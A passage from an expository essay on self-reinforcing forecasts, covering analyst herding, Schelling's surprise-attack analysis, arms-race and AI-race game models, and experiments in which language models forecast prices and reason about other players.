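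*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises a different doubt about such experiments. In an earlier study, a model read how many others had chosen each answer, and leading models immediately recognized what the researchers were testing. When the tested model had to infer the others' opinions from a discussion instead, herding shrank and sometimes disappeared. Hashemi and colleagues' agents also saw explicit counts, although they were responding to choices that other agents had really made, which avoids one problem with the earlier design.

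### Careers and prizes

Forecasters may follow the crowd even when they think it is wrong. Keynes wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". An investor who breaks with average opinion looks rash even after succeeding and gets little mercy after failing.

Banerjee contrasts his model with a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which managers want to convince an employer of their ability. Some managers have useful evidence and others worthless evidence, and none can tell which they have. If able managers tend to see the same things, agreeing with someone else looks like a sign of ability. A second manager may therefore copy the first and ignore her own evidence.

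The economists Hong, Kubik and Solomon found in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000) that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect from people with more to lose.

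Other forecasters gain by standing out. Suppose ten forecasters agree that the economy has a 60% chance of growing by 2% next year, a 30% chance of growing by 3% and a 10% chance of growing by 1%. Those who are right share a prize of 100 equally. If nine of them forecast 2%, the tenth can expect to win 6 by joining them and 30 by forecasting 3%. Nobody gains by switching once six forecast 2%, three forecast 3% and one forecasts 1%, since each of them then expects to win 10. Four of the ten therefore publish a forecast that they think will probably be wrong, even though all ten believe the same thing.

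Laster, Bennett and Geoum studied this incentive in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), using twenty years of published forecasts of American economic growth. Many forecasters regularly strayed far from the consensus, even though the consensus was more accurate than almost all of them. How far they strayed varied by industry in the way one would expect if some employers valued publicity more than others.

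This exaggeration makes individual forecasts worse, but it can leave the average unchanged. The ten forecasts in the example average 2.2%, which is the growth that all ten forecasters expect on average. When analysts herd to protect their jobs, each forecast may look reasonable, but averaging the forecasts does not remove the error they share.

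## How predicting a rival can produce an arms race

Two rivals who forecast each other can both be right and still bring about a result that neither wanted. Merton gives the example of two nations that each build up their weapons because they think war is inevitable. Forecasters who copy one another, by contrast, share a mistake about something other than each other, such as a company's profits.

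The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic analysis of this problem, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), for the RAND Corporation, an American defense research institute. It became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. In Schelling's example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the man wants to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and either thought gives the burglar a reason to shoot first. Schelling was mainly concerned with the United States and the Soviet Union, which might likewise attack each other out of fear even if both preferred peace.

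Schelling asked whether a temptation to attack, too small to cause an attack by itself, could grow as each side allowed for the other's fear, then for the other's fear of its own fear, and so on. Panic could have this effect, but he wanted to know whether it could also happen when both sides calculate correctly.

Schelling set up a game instead of giving each level of fear its own probability, since those probabilities would be unconnected guesses. In the game, peace is worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth zero to both. Each side has a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps by accident or because its leaders are irrational. If that probability is 20% for the rival, holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The two options are equally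 good at 50%, and attacking is better above that.

If both probabilities are below 50%, each side holds back and knows that the other will too, so fear of the other's fear doesn't make an attack more likely. If even one is above 50%, the other side attacks in self-defense, and the first side foresees this and attacks as well. The probabilities therefore either stay as they were or jump to certainty, rather than growing gradually.

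Schelling found that the danger does multiply when each side responds to it by becoming somewhat more likely to attack. A nervous man with a gun responds this way, and so does a committee whose members have different thresholds, because a greater danger wins a few more votes for attacking. The example that best fits a calculating government is an imperfect warning system, which may mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. When an attack seems more likely, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence. That raises the risk of attacking by mistake, which gives the rival a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

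As in the linear loop, this process settles between two identical sides if each responds to a rise in the other's risk of a false alarm with a smaller rise in its own. Even then, both sides end up with more false alarms than if they had decided together.

### A small chance of an aggressive rival

Later work showed that fear can also spread between governments that calculate without error. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Almost all governments in the model would prefer that neither side arm, but would arm if they expected their rival to. A few would arm regardless. Each government knows its own inclination but not its rival's, and inclinations vary continuously from very aggressive to very peaceful.

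The few aggressive governments arm. Some others are almost as inclined to arm, and the small chance of facing an aggressive rival is enough to make them do so. That makes arming a little more likely overall, which leads the next most inclined governments to arm, and so on. Under certain conditions this chain reaches every government, so an arms race is certain even though each side thinks the other is extremely unlikely to be truly aggressive. The chain continues only if governments vary enough in how inclined they are to arm. In a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, states want either war or security, with nothing in between, so if few enough states are warlike, the rest have no reason to arm.

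The linear loop is a simple illustration, though it is not the 2004 model. Suppose 2% of governments arm regardless of what they expect their rival to do, and each percentage point of expected arming by the rival adds 0.9 points to the share that arms. The multiplier is again 10, so the share that arms is q = 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 20%.

A simpler model in *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) shows where a number like 0.9 could come from. Suppose a government gains 2 by arming against an unarmed rival and loses 92 if its rival arms and it doesn't. The cost of arming varies between governments and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the rival arms with probability q, a government does better by arming when its cost is below 2 + 90q. The share that arms is therefore 0.02 + 0.9q, as in the illustration. In the next table, only the loss from being caught unarmed changes.

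| Loss if caught unarmed | Loop strength | Share that arms |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.50 | 4% |
| 92 | 0.90 | 20% |
| 98 | 0.96 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 100% |

In every row, only 2% of governments would arm against a rival that was certain not to. When the loss from being caught unarmed is 92, the 8% of governments whose costs of arming are higher than that would rather risk the loss than pay for weapons, and their restraint limits the spread of fear. When the loss reaches 100, no government has costs above it, so they all arm.

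### When expecting resistance leads to restraint

Weapons are strategic complements in these models, because each side has more reason to arm the more it expects the other to. With strategic substitutes, expecting the other side to do something gives each side less reason to do it. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who expects the other to keep going has a good reason to swerve.

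The formula from the 2011 model also covers this case if the gain from aggression exceeds the loss from giving way. Suppose two governments claim the same territory. Entering it unopposed is worth 60, letting the rival take it costs 10, and the cost of entering is again anywhere from 0 to 100. A government now enters if its cost is below 60 − 50q, where q is the probability that its rival enters. If governments expected no resistance, 60% would enter. Once they allow for the chance that the rival enters, only 40% do. This is negative feedback, with a loop strength of −0.5. Baliga and Sjöström remark that uncertainty can promote peace in such situations by keeping greed in check.

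The same news can therefore have opposite effects. A report that the rival is more aggressive than expected leads a frightened government to arm, but may persuade a greedy one to hold back. A government that bluffs to make its rival hold back should likewise look peaceful to a frightened rival and tough to a greedy one. Rivals may compete to model each other more deeply, but a better model won't by itself bring peace if it shows that the rival is afraid.

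### What talk and inspection can change

In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann raised a reason to doubt that talk can prevent an arms race. Whether or not a government plans to arm, it is better off if its rival doesn't, so even the most aggressive government has a reason to claim peaceful intentions.

Baliga and Sjöström found that governments can avoid this arms race if each first announces that it is a "hawk" or a "dove". The most peaceful governments say "dove" because they hope for peace, and the most aggressive say it because they hope to catch a peaceful rival unarmed. Those in between, who are fairly tough but not set on arming, say "hawk". This makes the rival more likely to arm, but it lets them predict what the rival will do, which matters most to them. If both say "hawk", neither arms, because each knows that the other isn't one of the most aggressive. If only one says "hawk",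 both arm. If both say "dove", the peaceful ones stay unarmed and accept a small risk that the rival is aggressive and will arm. The risk is small because the fairly tough governments, which might otherwise have armed out of fear and frightened others into arming, have identified themselves by saying "hawk".

How well talking works depends on how rare aggression is. With a gain of 2, a loss of 110 and costs up to 100, every government arms if they can't talk. If they can, both sides stay unarmed about half the time. In that case, about 24% of governments are in the most aggressive group, 6% in the middle and 70% in the peaceful group, according to the equations in the 2011 paper. If the gain is only 0.01, so that one government in 10,000 would arm regardless, talking keeps both sides unarmed about 93% of the time. But there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores what the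 others say.

Hitler acted as a false dove in 1935, when Germany signed an agreement that limited its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. He used such treaties to gain time to rearm. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, may both have been sincere when they agreed to a nuclear test ban in 1963. Outsiders can also use words or gestures to revive fear. The 2011 paper's example of such a provocation is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

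Talk can't solve the problem if both sides would attack even a peaceful rival, or if the danger comes from false alarms. Two governments could agree to make their warning systems less sensitive, but Schelling saw that neither could easily check that the other had done so. The sensitivity depends on how long someone would wait for better evidence in an emergency, which inspectors can't observe.

Schelling therefore looked for changes that a rival could see. A rich country might pay to improve its rival's warning system, since it would suffer from the rival's false alarms. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. The rich country might also visibly limit its own ability to attack by surprise. He approved of the American "open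 skies" proposal of 1955 because a country that isn't planning a surprise attack gains by letting its rival see that.

Schelling also found that more weapons can sometimes make both sides safer. Suppose that each missile fired has an even chance of destroying one of the rival's, and that the rival needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to fire just over 200 missiles at a rival that had 200, more than 800 at a rival that had 400, and more than 2,400 at a rival that had 800. When both sides have larger forces, each has less to gain by striking first and less to fear from waiting.

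Under strategic substitutes, openness can backfire. A government that allows inspectors to confirm its weakness gives a greedy rival a reason to move in.

### Racing to build AI

Some AI companies and politicians argue that their country must race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses the best humans at every mental task. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so neither needs to predict the other. The high payoff for racing alone reflects the belief that whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else.

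Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view and lower two of the numbers. A race between both sides is worth 1 instead of 2, because haste makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI or that one country will start a war to stop another. Racing alone is worth 3 instead of 4, because a lead might not bring domination if rivals can steal or sabotage the technology. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

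Under the numbers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, which they intend only as a ranking, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is better if the rival races. Even a slight doubt that the rival will hold back therefore makes racing the better choice. But they also expect cooperation to bring further benefits. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be better as long as the chance of the rival racing was below 50%, so each side's choice would depend on its forecast of the other.

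They also answer the objection that rivals will race anyway. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they don't think any real rival is like that. A country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too, so the belief in a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. (Forecasts of AI progress may also help fulfill themselves by attracting investment.) In 2025 they did not think a true AGI race had begun, partly because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced AI. With their numbers, holding back is the better choice if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for instance from 90% to below 60%. The payoff table can't show whether restraint would have that large an effect on real governments.

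Deterrence is another possible answer. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that states should threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligent AI, so that none would try. The plan relies on states holding back because they expect resistance, as in chicken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it works only if the states already believe in it. They also worry that a state might wrongly conclude that a rival was training an advanced system in a certain data center and fire missiles at it, which would be a new version of Schelling's false alarm.

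### An experiment with safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each company chose Safe development, which moved it one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other company did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

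The company in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 for a tie, but it could then lose everything. Its chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 10%, always choosing Unsafe was better than always choosing Safe, whether the opponent always chose Safe or always chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 90%, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each, compared with about 7 each for two who always chose Unsafe, but participants still often chose Unsafe.

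The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which the researchers added later.

In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In the analysis planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being less safe than others in general, this effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of falling behind was barely significant in one version of the analysis, not significant in another, and slightly reversed in a simpler one. Participants could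 see their opponent's past choices, so they may have been copying or retaliating instead of predicting.

### Watching a rival with a delay

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms profit from advancing a technology, but their progress can cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. If each can see the other's progress immediately, they don't race forever, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. Real companies, however, often learn about a rival's progress late.

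If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so both firms may race until disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if time is measured in years, a race leads to disaster after one year on average. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Racing is so harmful in this example that firms have a reason to stop even when news travels very slowly.

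Distrust makes stopping harder, and faster news doesn't always help. Suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and thinks that otherwise the rival will never stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, stopping together at the start is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, rational firms always race, because the news is fast enough that each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, but too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news takes less than about 0.6 years.

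*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, reaches a simpler conclusion about openness. In its model, firms can slow down and speed up again, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm can agree to keep pace with safety research and threaten to race if the other breaks away. Openness strengthens this threat because each firm would notice sooner if the other broke the agreement.

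In the model, outsiders see a firm's new technology only after a delay, when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races can build a lead in the meantime, so joint restraint is workable only if the delay is short enough. The longest workable delay can be calculated from the model's formulas, using the profit and discount rates from one of the paper's examples. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and disaster strikes at a rate of 0.9 per period whenever the firms are ahead of safety research, that delay is 0.61 periods. If the disaster rate is 0.6, it is only 0.09 periods. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms could shorten the delay.

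With the same figures but no delay, restraint can't last in this model if the disaster rate is below 0.5, and the firms race for the prize whatever they predict of each other. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Above 1, restraint is an equilibrium but constant racing is not. The model assumes that both firms know the risk, but real firms may disagree about it.

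Outsiders can't easily tell whether rivals are racing out of fear or for gain. Baliga and Sjöström note that historians of old wars have the same difficulty, for example in deciding whether Russia wanted to control the Turkish Straits for safety or for gain. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, though he doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. Their answers fit a race driven by fear, but a company that intended to keep racing would also want its rivals to believe it was willing to stop.

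## Whether better prediction of others steadies the loop: laboratory and simulation evidence

In theory, better predictors can either calm a forecast loop or make its swings larger. Those who can work out the fixed point, as Guesnerie's farmers did, don't reinforce a false rumor. But in a positive loop where most people are wrong, the most accurate forecast is close to their mistaken one, so a better predictor may join a swing and amplify it. Only experiments and simulations can show when each outcome occurs.

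### A market that produces bubbles

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, had groups of six people forecast a share price for 50 periods. The share paid an average dividend of 3 per period and money in the bank earned 5%, so its fundamental value was 3/0.05, or 60. The participants knew both figures and could have worked this out. They did not know the rule that set the price:

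price now = (average forecast of the next period's price + 3) / 1.05

The loop strength was 1/1.05, as in the positive markets of the Amsterdam experiment, where prices drifted slowly around 60. In this experiment, five of the six groups produced bubbles. The six groups' highest prices averaged about 790, and after a bubble peaked, the price typically fell by half within about three periods. Hommes and colleagues thought trend-chasing drove the bubbles, and found that members of a group tended to settle on the same forecasting strategy.

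Much of this may be because people had to forecast two periods ahead, rather than one as in the Amsterdam market. Today's price depended on forecasts of tomorrow's, which people made knowing prices only up to yesterday's. Suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 61. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 1 each period would forecast 62 when looking one period ahead, but 63 when looking two periods ahead. The table shows what the price rule then does.

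| Period | All six add two rises | Five add two rises, one always forecasts 60 | All six add one rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 4 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 62.7 |
| 6 | 83.6 | 67.7 | 63.7 |
| 8 | 140.1 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| 10 | 323.2 | 62.7 | 63.5 |

The swings die away if forecasters add less than 1.05 times the latest rise and grow if they add more. A loop strength below 1 therefore doesn't prevent a bubble when people follow trends. Straight-line forecasts also fall short during the climb. When all six forecasters add twice the latest rise, their forecast for period 6 is 73, but the price reaches 84. A forecaster who notices this will expect the rise to speed up, which makes it speed up more.

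A single forecaster who always predicts 60 reverses the first surge before the price reaches 69, although later swings still grow. But in periods 4 to 9, the five trend-followers' forecasts are closer to the price than 60 is, so they earn more than the forecaster who holds the price down.

Even a forecast that the price will climb forever can be correct. If everyone expects the price's distance from 60 to grow by exactly 5% a period, the distance will grow at that rate. Most of the bubbles with human participants grew faster, so the participants in them had not found this other self-fulfilling path.

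### Fifteen language models in the same market

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran this market with language models in place of people. In the main experiment, they tested fifteen models, with six copies of one model in each market. They gave the models nearly the same instructions as the human participants had received. They counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. The table compares eight of the models with the human groups.

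| Six forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 204 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 430 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 425 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 255 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 187 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 145 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 6 | 76 | – | – |
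| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | – | – |

Only five of the fifteen models formed bubbles. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at or very near 60, and Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. The other seven formed no bubbles but forecast poorly, and at least 79% of each model's copies made forecasts with a measurable bias.

Saxena and colleagues concluded that models of intermediate ability were the most prone to bubbles. They measured ability by averaging scores on three tests of mathematics, science and programming. They also showed every model the same gently accelerating prices and recorded its next forecast. The weaker models mostly did not extrapolate strongly enough to start a bubble. The strongest usually worked out the share's fundamental value and forecast that. The intermediate models could fit an accelerating curve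 to the prices and would forecast further rises along it, but they seldom mentioned the fundamental value.

The best evidence that ability itself matters comes from Qwen3-14B, which can run with its step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. Telling the model to look for curved trends, with reasoning still off, produced bubbles in 52% of runs. Reasoning made this model's market less stable because the model used it to extrapolate.

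The pattern across models is less certain. The fifteen models came from five developers and differ in more than ability, and o3, a strong model for its time, formed a bubble in every run. Some of the models had probably also read about the original experiment, since o3, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash could name the study the instructions came from when asked. None of them guessed how high the human bubbles had gone, and they didn't simply repeat the published results. Still, a model that knows the experiment may find 60 more easily than one that has to work it out.

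Developers have since released much stronger models than any of these. If the pattern holds, six copies of a current model should keep the price near 60. A current model's behavior is harder to predict when it is grouped with weaker forecasters.

### Mixing strong and weak forecasters

A forecast of 60 is right only if the other forecasters also predict 60. Saxena and colleagues therefore put six different models in one market. In markets made up only of copies of one model, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always formed bubbles, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at or near 60, and the other two did neither.

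Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs, although only a third of the forecasters were prone to them. Six of those runs were far more volatile in the second half than in the first, so early calm did not guarantee later calm. The price went well above 650, which is about the highest it could have reached if the two steady models had both kept forecasting 60, so they must have changed their forecasts. The models' errors also overlapped despite their different training. About 41% of the average squared error came from error in the group's average forecast rather than disagreement within the group.

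*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with older models, which bought and sold a share with a fundamental value of 14 instead of only forecasting its price. In markets of twenty copies of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o traded close to 14, while Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 produced bubbles, all far smaller than those in human markets. When 24 traders of six kinds shared a market, one of three runs had a clear bubble, though three runs are too few to say how common such bubbles are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had kept to fundamental value among their own copies, finished third and fifth of the six on average.

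Saxena and colleagues placed one strong model among five copies of Qwen3-14B to see how it would adapt. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60. When this earned them little of the 1,300 available per period for a perfect forecast, they started to follow the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously, at first blending the fundamental value with the trend. Gemini-3-Flash worked out how the others seemed to be forecasting, predicted their next forecasts and based its own on those.

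| Sixth forecaster | Its average earnings | Average earnings of the five Qwen3-14B copies | Periods to peak | Periods for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

The bubbles rose and fell faster with Gemini-3-Flash in the market and more slowly with GPT-5 Mini. Gemini-3-Flash predicted the other traders best and earned more than they did. GPT-5 Mini calmed the market but earned less than the trend-followers around it, like the forecaster who stuck to 60 in the worked example. If investors moved their money to the best forecaster, it would go to the model that made the swings sharper.

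Two models are limited evidence for that conclusion. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price rule, which was not in its instructions, so it may have earned more partly because it knew more about the experiment. Every one of these markets had a bubble, so the sixth forecaster changed the bubble's shape but did not cause or prevent it. The price rose only slightly faster with Gemini-3-Flash than with six copies of Qwen3-14B, and most of the difference was in how quickly it fell.

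### When many foragers look ahead

Trend-followers in a share market help make one another's predictions come true, but where people want to avoid each other, good predictors can make one another's predictions fail. Rupprecht and Vural (2016), in *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms*, simulated 5,000 foragers feeding on a resource that spreads across a square. Foragers without foresight always move toward denser food nearby. Predictors calculate how the food will change over a fixed time, including how much the others will eat, and head for places that will still be rich in food.

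The predictors make this calculation in rounds. They first assume that everyone will simply move toward denser food, and work out where the food will run low. They use this to plan new paths, work out what happens if all the predictors take those paths, and plan again. If the paths stop changing between rounds, the predictors have found a consistent forecast.

When few of the 5,000 foragers could predict, those who could ate more than the rest, and looking further ahead helped them. Predictors did worse than foragers without foresight once they made up roughly a third of the population. This threshold was about 1,850 predictors with a short horizon and about 1,650 with a horizon about three times as long. When all the foragers were predictors, looking further ahead lowered their food intake, and their planned paths changed more from round to round.

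Rupprecht and Vural could see why from videos of the simulation. The richest spot attracts a crowd, so a predictor does better at the next-best spot if few others go there. But nearby predictors all pick the same next-best spot and crowd it. In the next round they all avoid it and crowd somewhere else.

A small example shows why the number of predictors matters. Suppose that 100 foragers choose between two equally good patches, and that those who don't predict the others' choices favor the first by 60 to 40. With 10 predictors, the other 90 split 54 to 36. The predictors all go to the second patch, which is still less crowded, with 46 foragers. With 40 predictors, the others split 36 to 24, and the predictors raise the second patch's total to 64. Any one of them would have done better at the first patch, but if they all switch, it will have 76. The predictors can all choose the second patch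 without making it the more crowded one only if there are 16 or fewer of them.

Rupprecht and Vural added random movement to break up the crowds, but it only made the predictors do worse. They expect the same instability wherever many predictors with conflicting interests strongly affect what they predict. The simulation supports a narrower claim, because all its predictors have the same information, make the same calculation and replace their whole plan in every round. The farmers in Guesnerie's second market reached the fixed point by moving their forecasts only halfway each season, and the foragers in the simulation might do better with a similar rule. Rupprecht and Vural acknowledge that some other method of calculation might settle. Foresight also had little benefit, raising the predictors' intake by less than 1% in two runs with 500 predictors.

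### More foresight, larger errors

An economic model supports a similar warning. In *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents*, Islah and Light (2025) studied households that decide how much to save while the economy moves between good and bad times. Their combined savings make up the economy's capital, which determines the interest rate and so affects how much each household wants to save. A household with one period of foresight works out what capital will be next period in good times and in bad, and assumes it will stay constant after that. A household with no foresight assumes that capital will stay at today's level.

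In the simulations, the household made larger forecast errors with one period of foresight than with none. Its average error in forecasting capital one period ahead rose from 0.398% to 1.080%, and its average error three periods ahead rose from 0.915% to 1.515%. Capital also varied more as foresight increased. Its standard deviation was 0.265 with no foresight, 0.324 with one period and 0.377 with two.

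Households that expect capital to change adjust their savings in advance, and when they all do so, capital changes more. They also revise their plans every period, because they can then see one period further ahead. Their earlier forecasts assumed that everyone would stick to the old plans. Islah and Light found the same pattern in a model of firms that invest in production capacity.

The errors cannot keep growing as foresight deepens, because households with unlimited foresight would have rational expectations and their errors would vanish. The errors are therefore largest at some intermediate depth of foresight. Islah and Light calculated results for at most two periods of foresight, so their results don't show where the errors begin to fall. The pattern resembles the share market, where models of middling ability formed bubbles, but the cause is different. Those models simply extended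 a curve, whereas the households' forecasts are as consistent as their short horizon allows.

In this economy, too, the most accurate forecasts do not produce the steadiest outcomes. The standard deviation of capital was highest, at 0.483, in a standard approximation of the economy with unlimited foresight, where households would make the smallest errors. Those swings are a response to real changes in the economy, so they are not a failure in the way that a bubble is, a difference that a study measuring only volatility would miss.

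### How many steps ahead

These results raise the question of how deeply forecasters reason about each other. One way to count the steps in their reasoning is to use the guessing game Nagel studied in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two thirds of the average. A level-0 player, who doesn't think about the others, picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8.

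People's first guesses in Nagel's experiment averaged 36.7. Two thirds of that is about 24.5, so level-2 players did well, and anyone who had reasoned all the way to zero would have done badly. A player wins by reasoning one step further than most others. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) applies the same idea to a repeated game, where players at each level choose a plan for the whole game. Level-0 players pick a plan at random, and level-1 players choose the best response to a random plan.

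If everyone tries to stay one step ahead, the whole group should reason more and more deeply. Whether this steadies the loop depends on the loop's strength, because an extra level of reasoning changes a forecast in the same way as a round of copying the last outcome. In the guessing game, guesses would settle at zero. In the share market, forecasters who reasoned about a constant price would get less than 5% closer to the fixed point with each step. When b is −1.5, each step takes them further away.

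### How deeply language models reason

Language models can work through steps of reasoning about another player better than people can, if told how many steps to take. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four models on games in which players at each level up to at least 9 make a different choice. In one game, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24. Level-0 players ask for 70, level-1 players ask for 68, and so on down to level-10 players, who ask for 50. Earlier experiments found that people reach about four levels at most.

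When the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, three of the models gave exactly the right response in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short. The models' mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps, and seldom from miscalculating one.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level of reasoning from 30 past moves. Even with fairly consistent opponents, accuracy fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game, though it stayed above 80% in the game with amounts from 50 to 70. Against an opponent who wasn't reasoning at all, the models often identified the opponent's move correctly but then reasoned several steps beyond it when one step would have been right. Real forecasters usually have to infer the level too, since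 nobody tells a trader how deeply the rest of the market is thinking.

All four models were more accurate in trials where their written reasoning addressed what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning did so in 6% of trials, and DeepSeek v4 Pro's in 66%. This correlation doesn't prove that such reasoning improved accuracy, but it suggests that a model can have the skill and often not use it.

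Smaller models may also fail to act on their own beliefs. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models of different sizes played the guessing game. The smaller models' choices were inconsistent with their stated beliefs, and this made them play worse. In Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, when models knew their opponent's level, their choices nearly always matched their stated beliefs.

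### Whether models change their minds during play

A race also requires players to revise their view of one another during the game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, concluded that language models don't do this. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in two games. In a one-shot version of the guessing game, each size kept to one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Larger models generally guessed lower, but the largest guessed 44.4 almost every time.

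The evidence about revision comes from the other game. Each member of a group of four decides how many of their 20 tokens to put in a shared pot, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each member. The group gains if everyone contributes, but each member does better by keeping their own tokens. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. Contributions by models of every size rose slightly, and even the largest model usually contributed as before in a known final round.

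This shows that the models did not behave like people, but they may still have been responding to one another, because a player who sees the others keep contributing has little evidence that they are about to stop. Teo also notes that larger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini changed their approach during play in the share market, so a fixed level cannot be a general feature of language models.

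Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tested whether models that improve with experience are really reasoning about the other players. They had 50 copies of GPT-5 decide in each of six rounds whether to join a project. The cost of joining changed each round, and the benefit grew with the number who joined. Each extra person expected to join led about 0.25 more to join in one version of the game and 0.75 more in the other, so these figures are roughly the loop strengths. The right decision depended on the current cost, not on past rounds.

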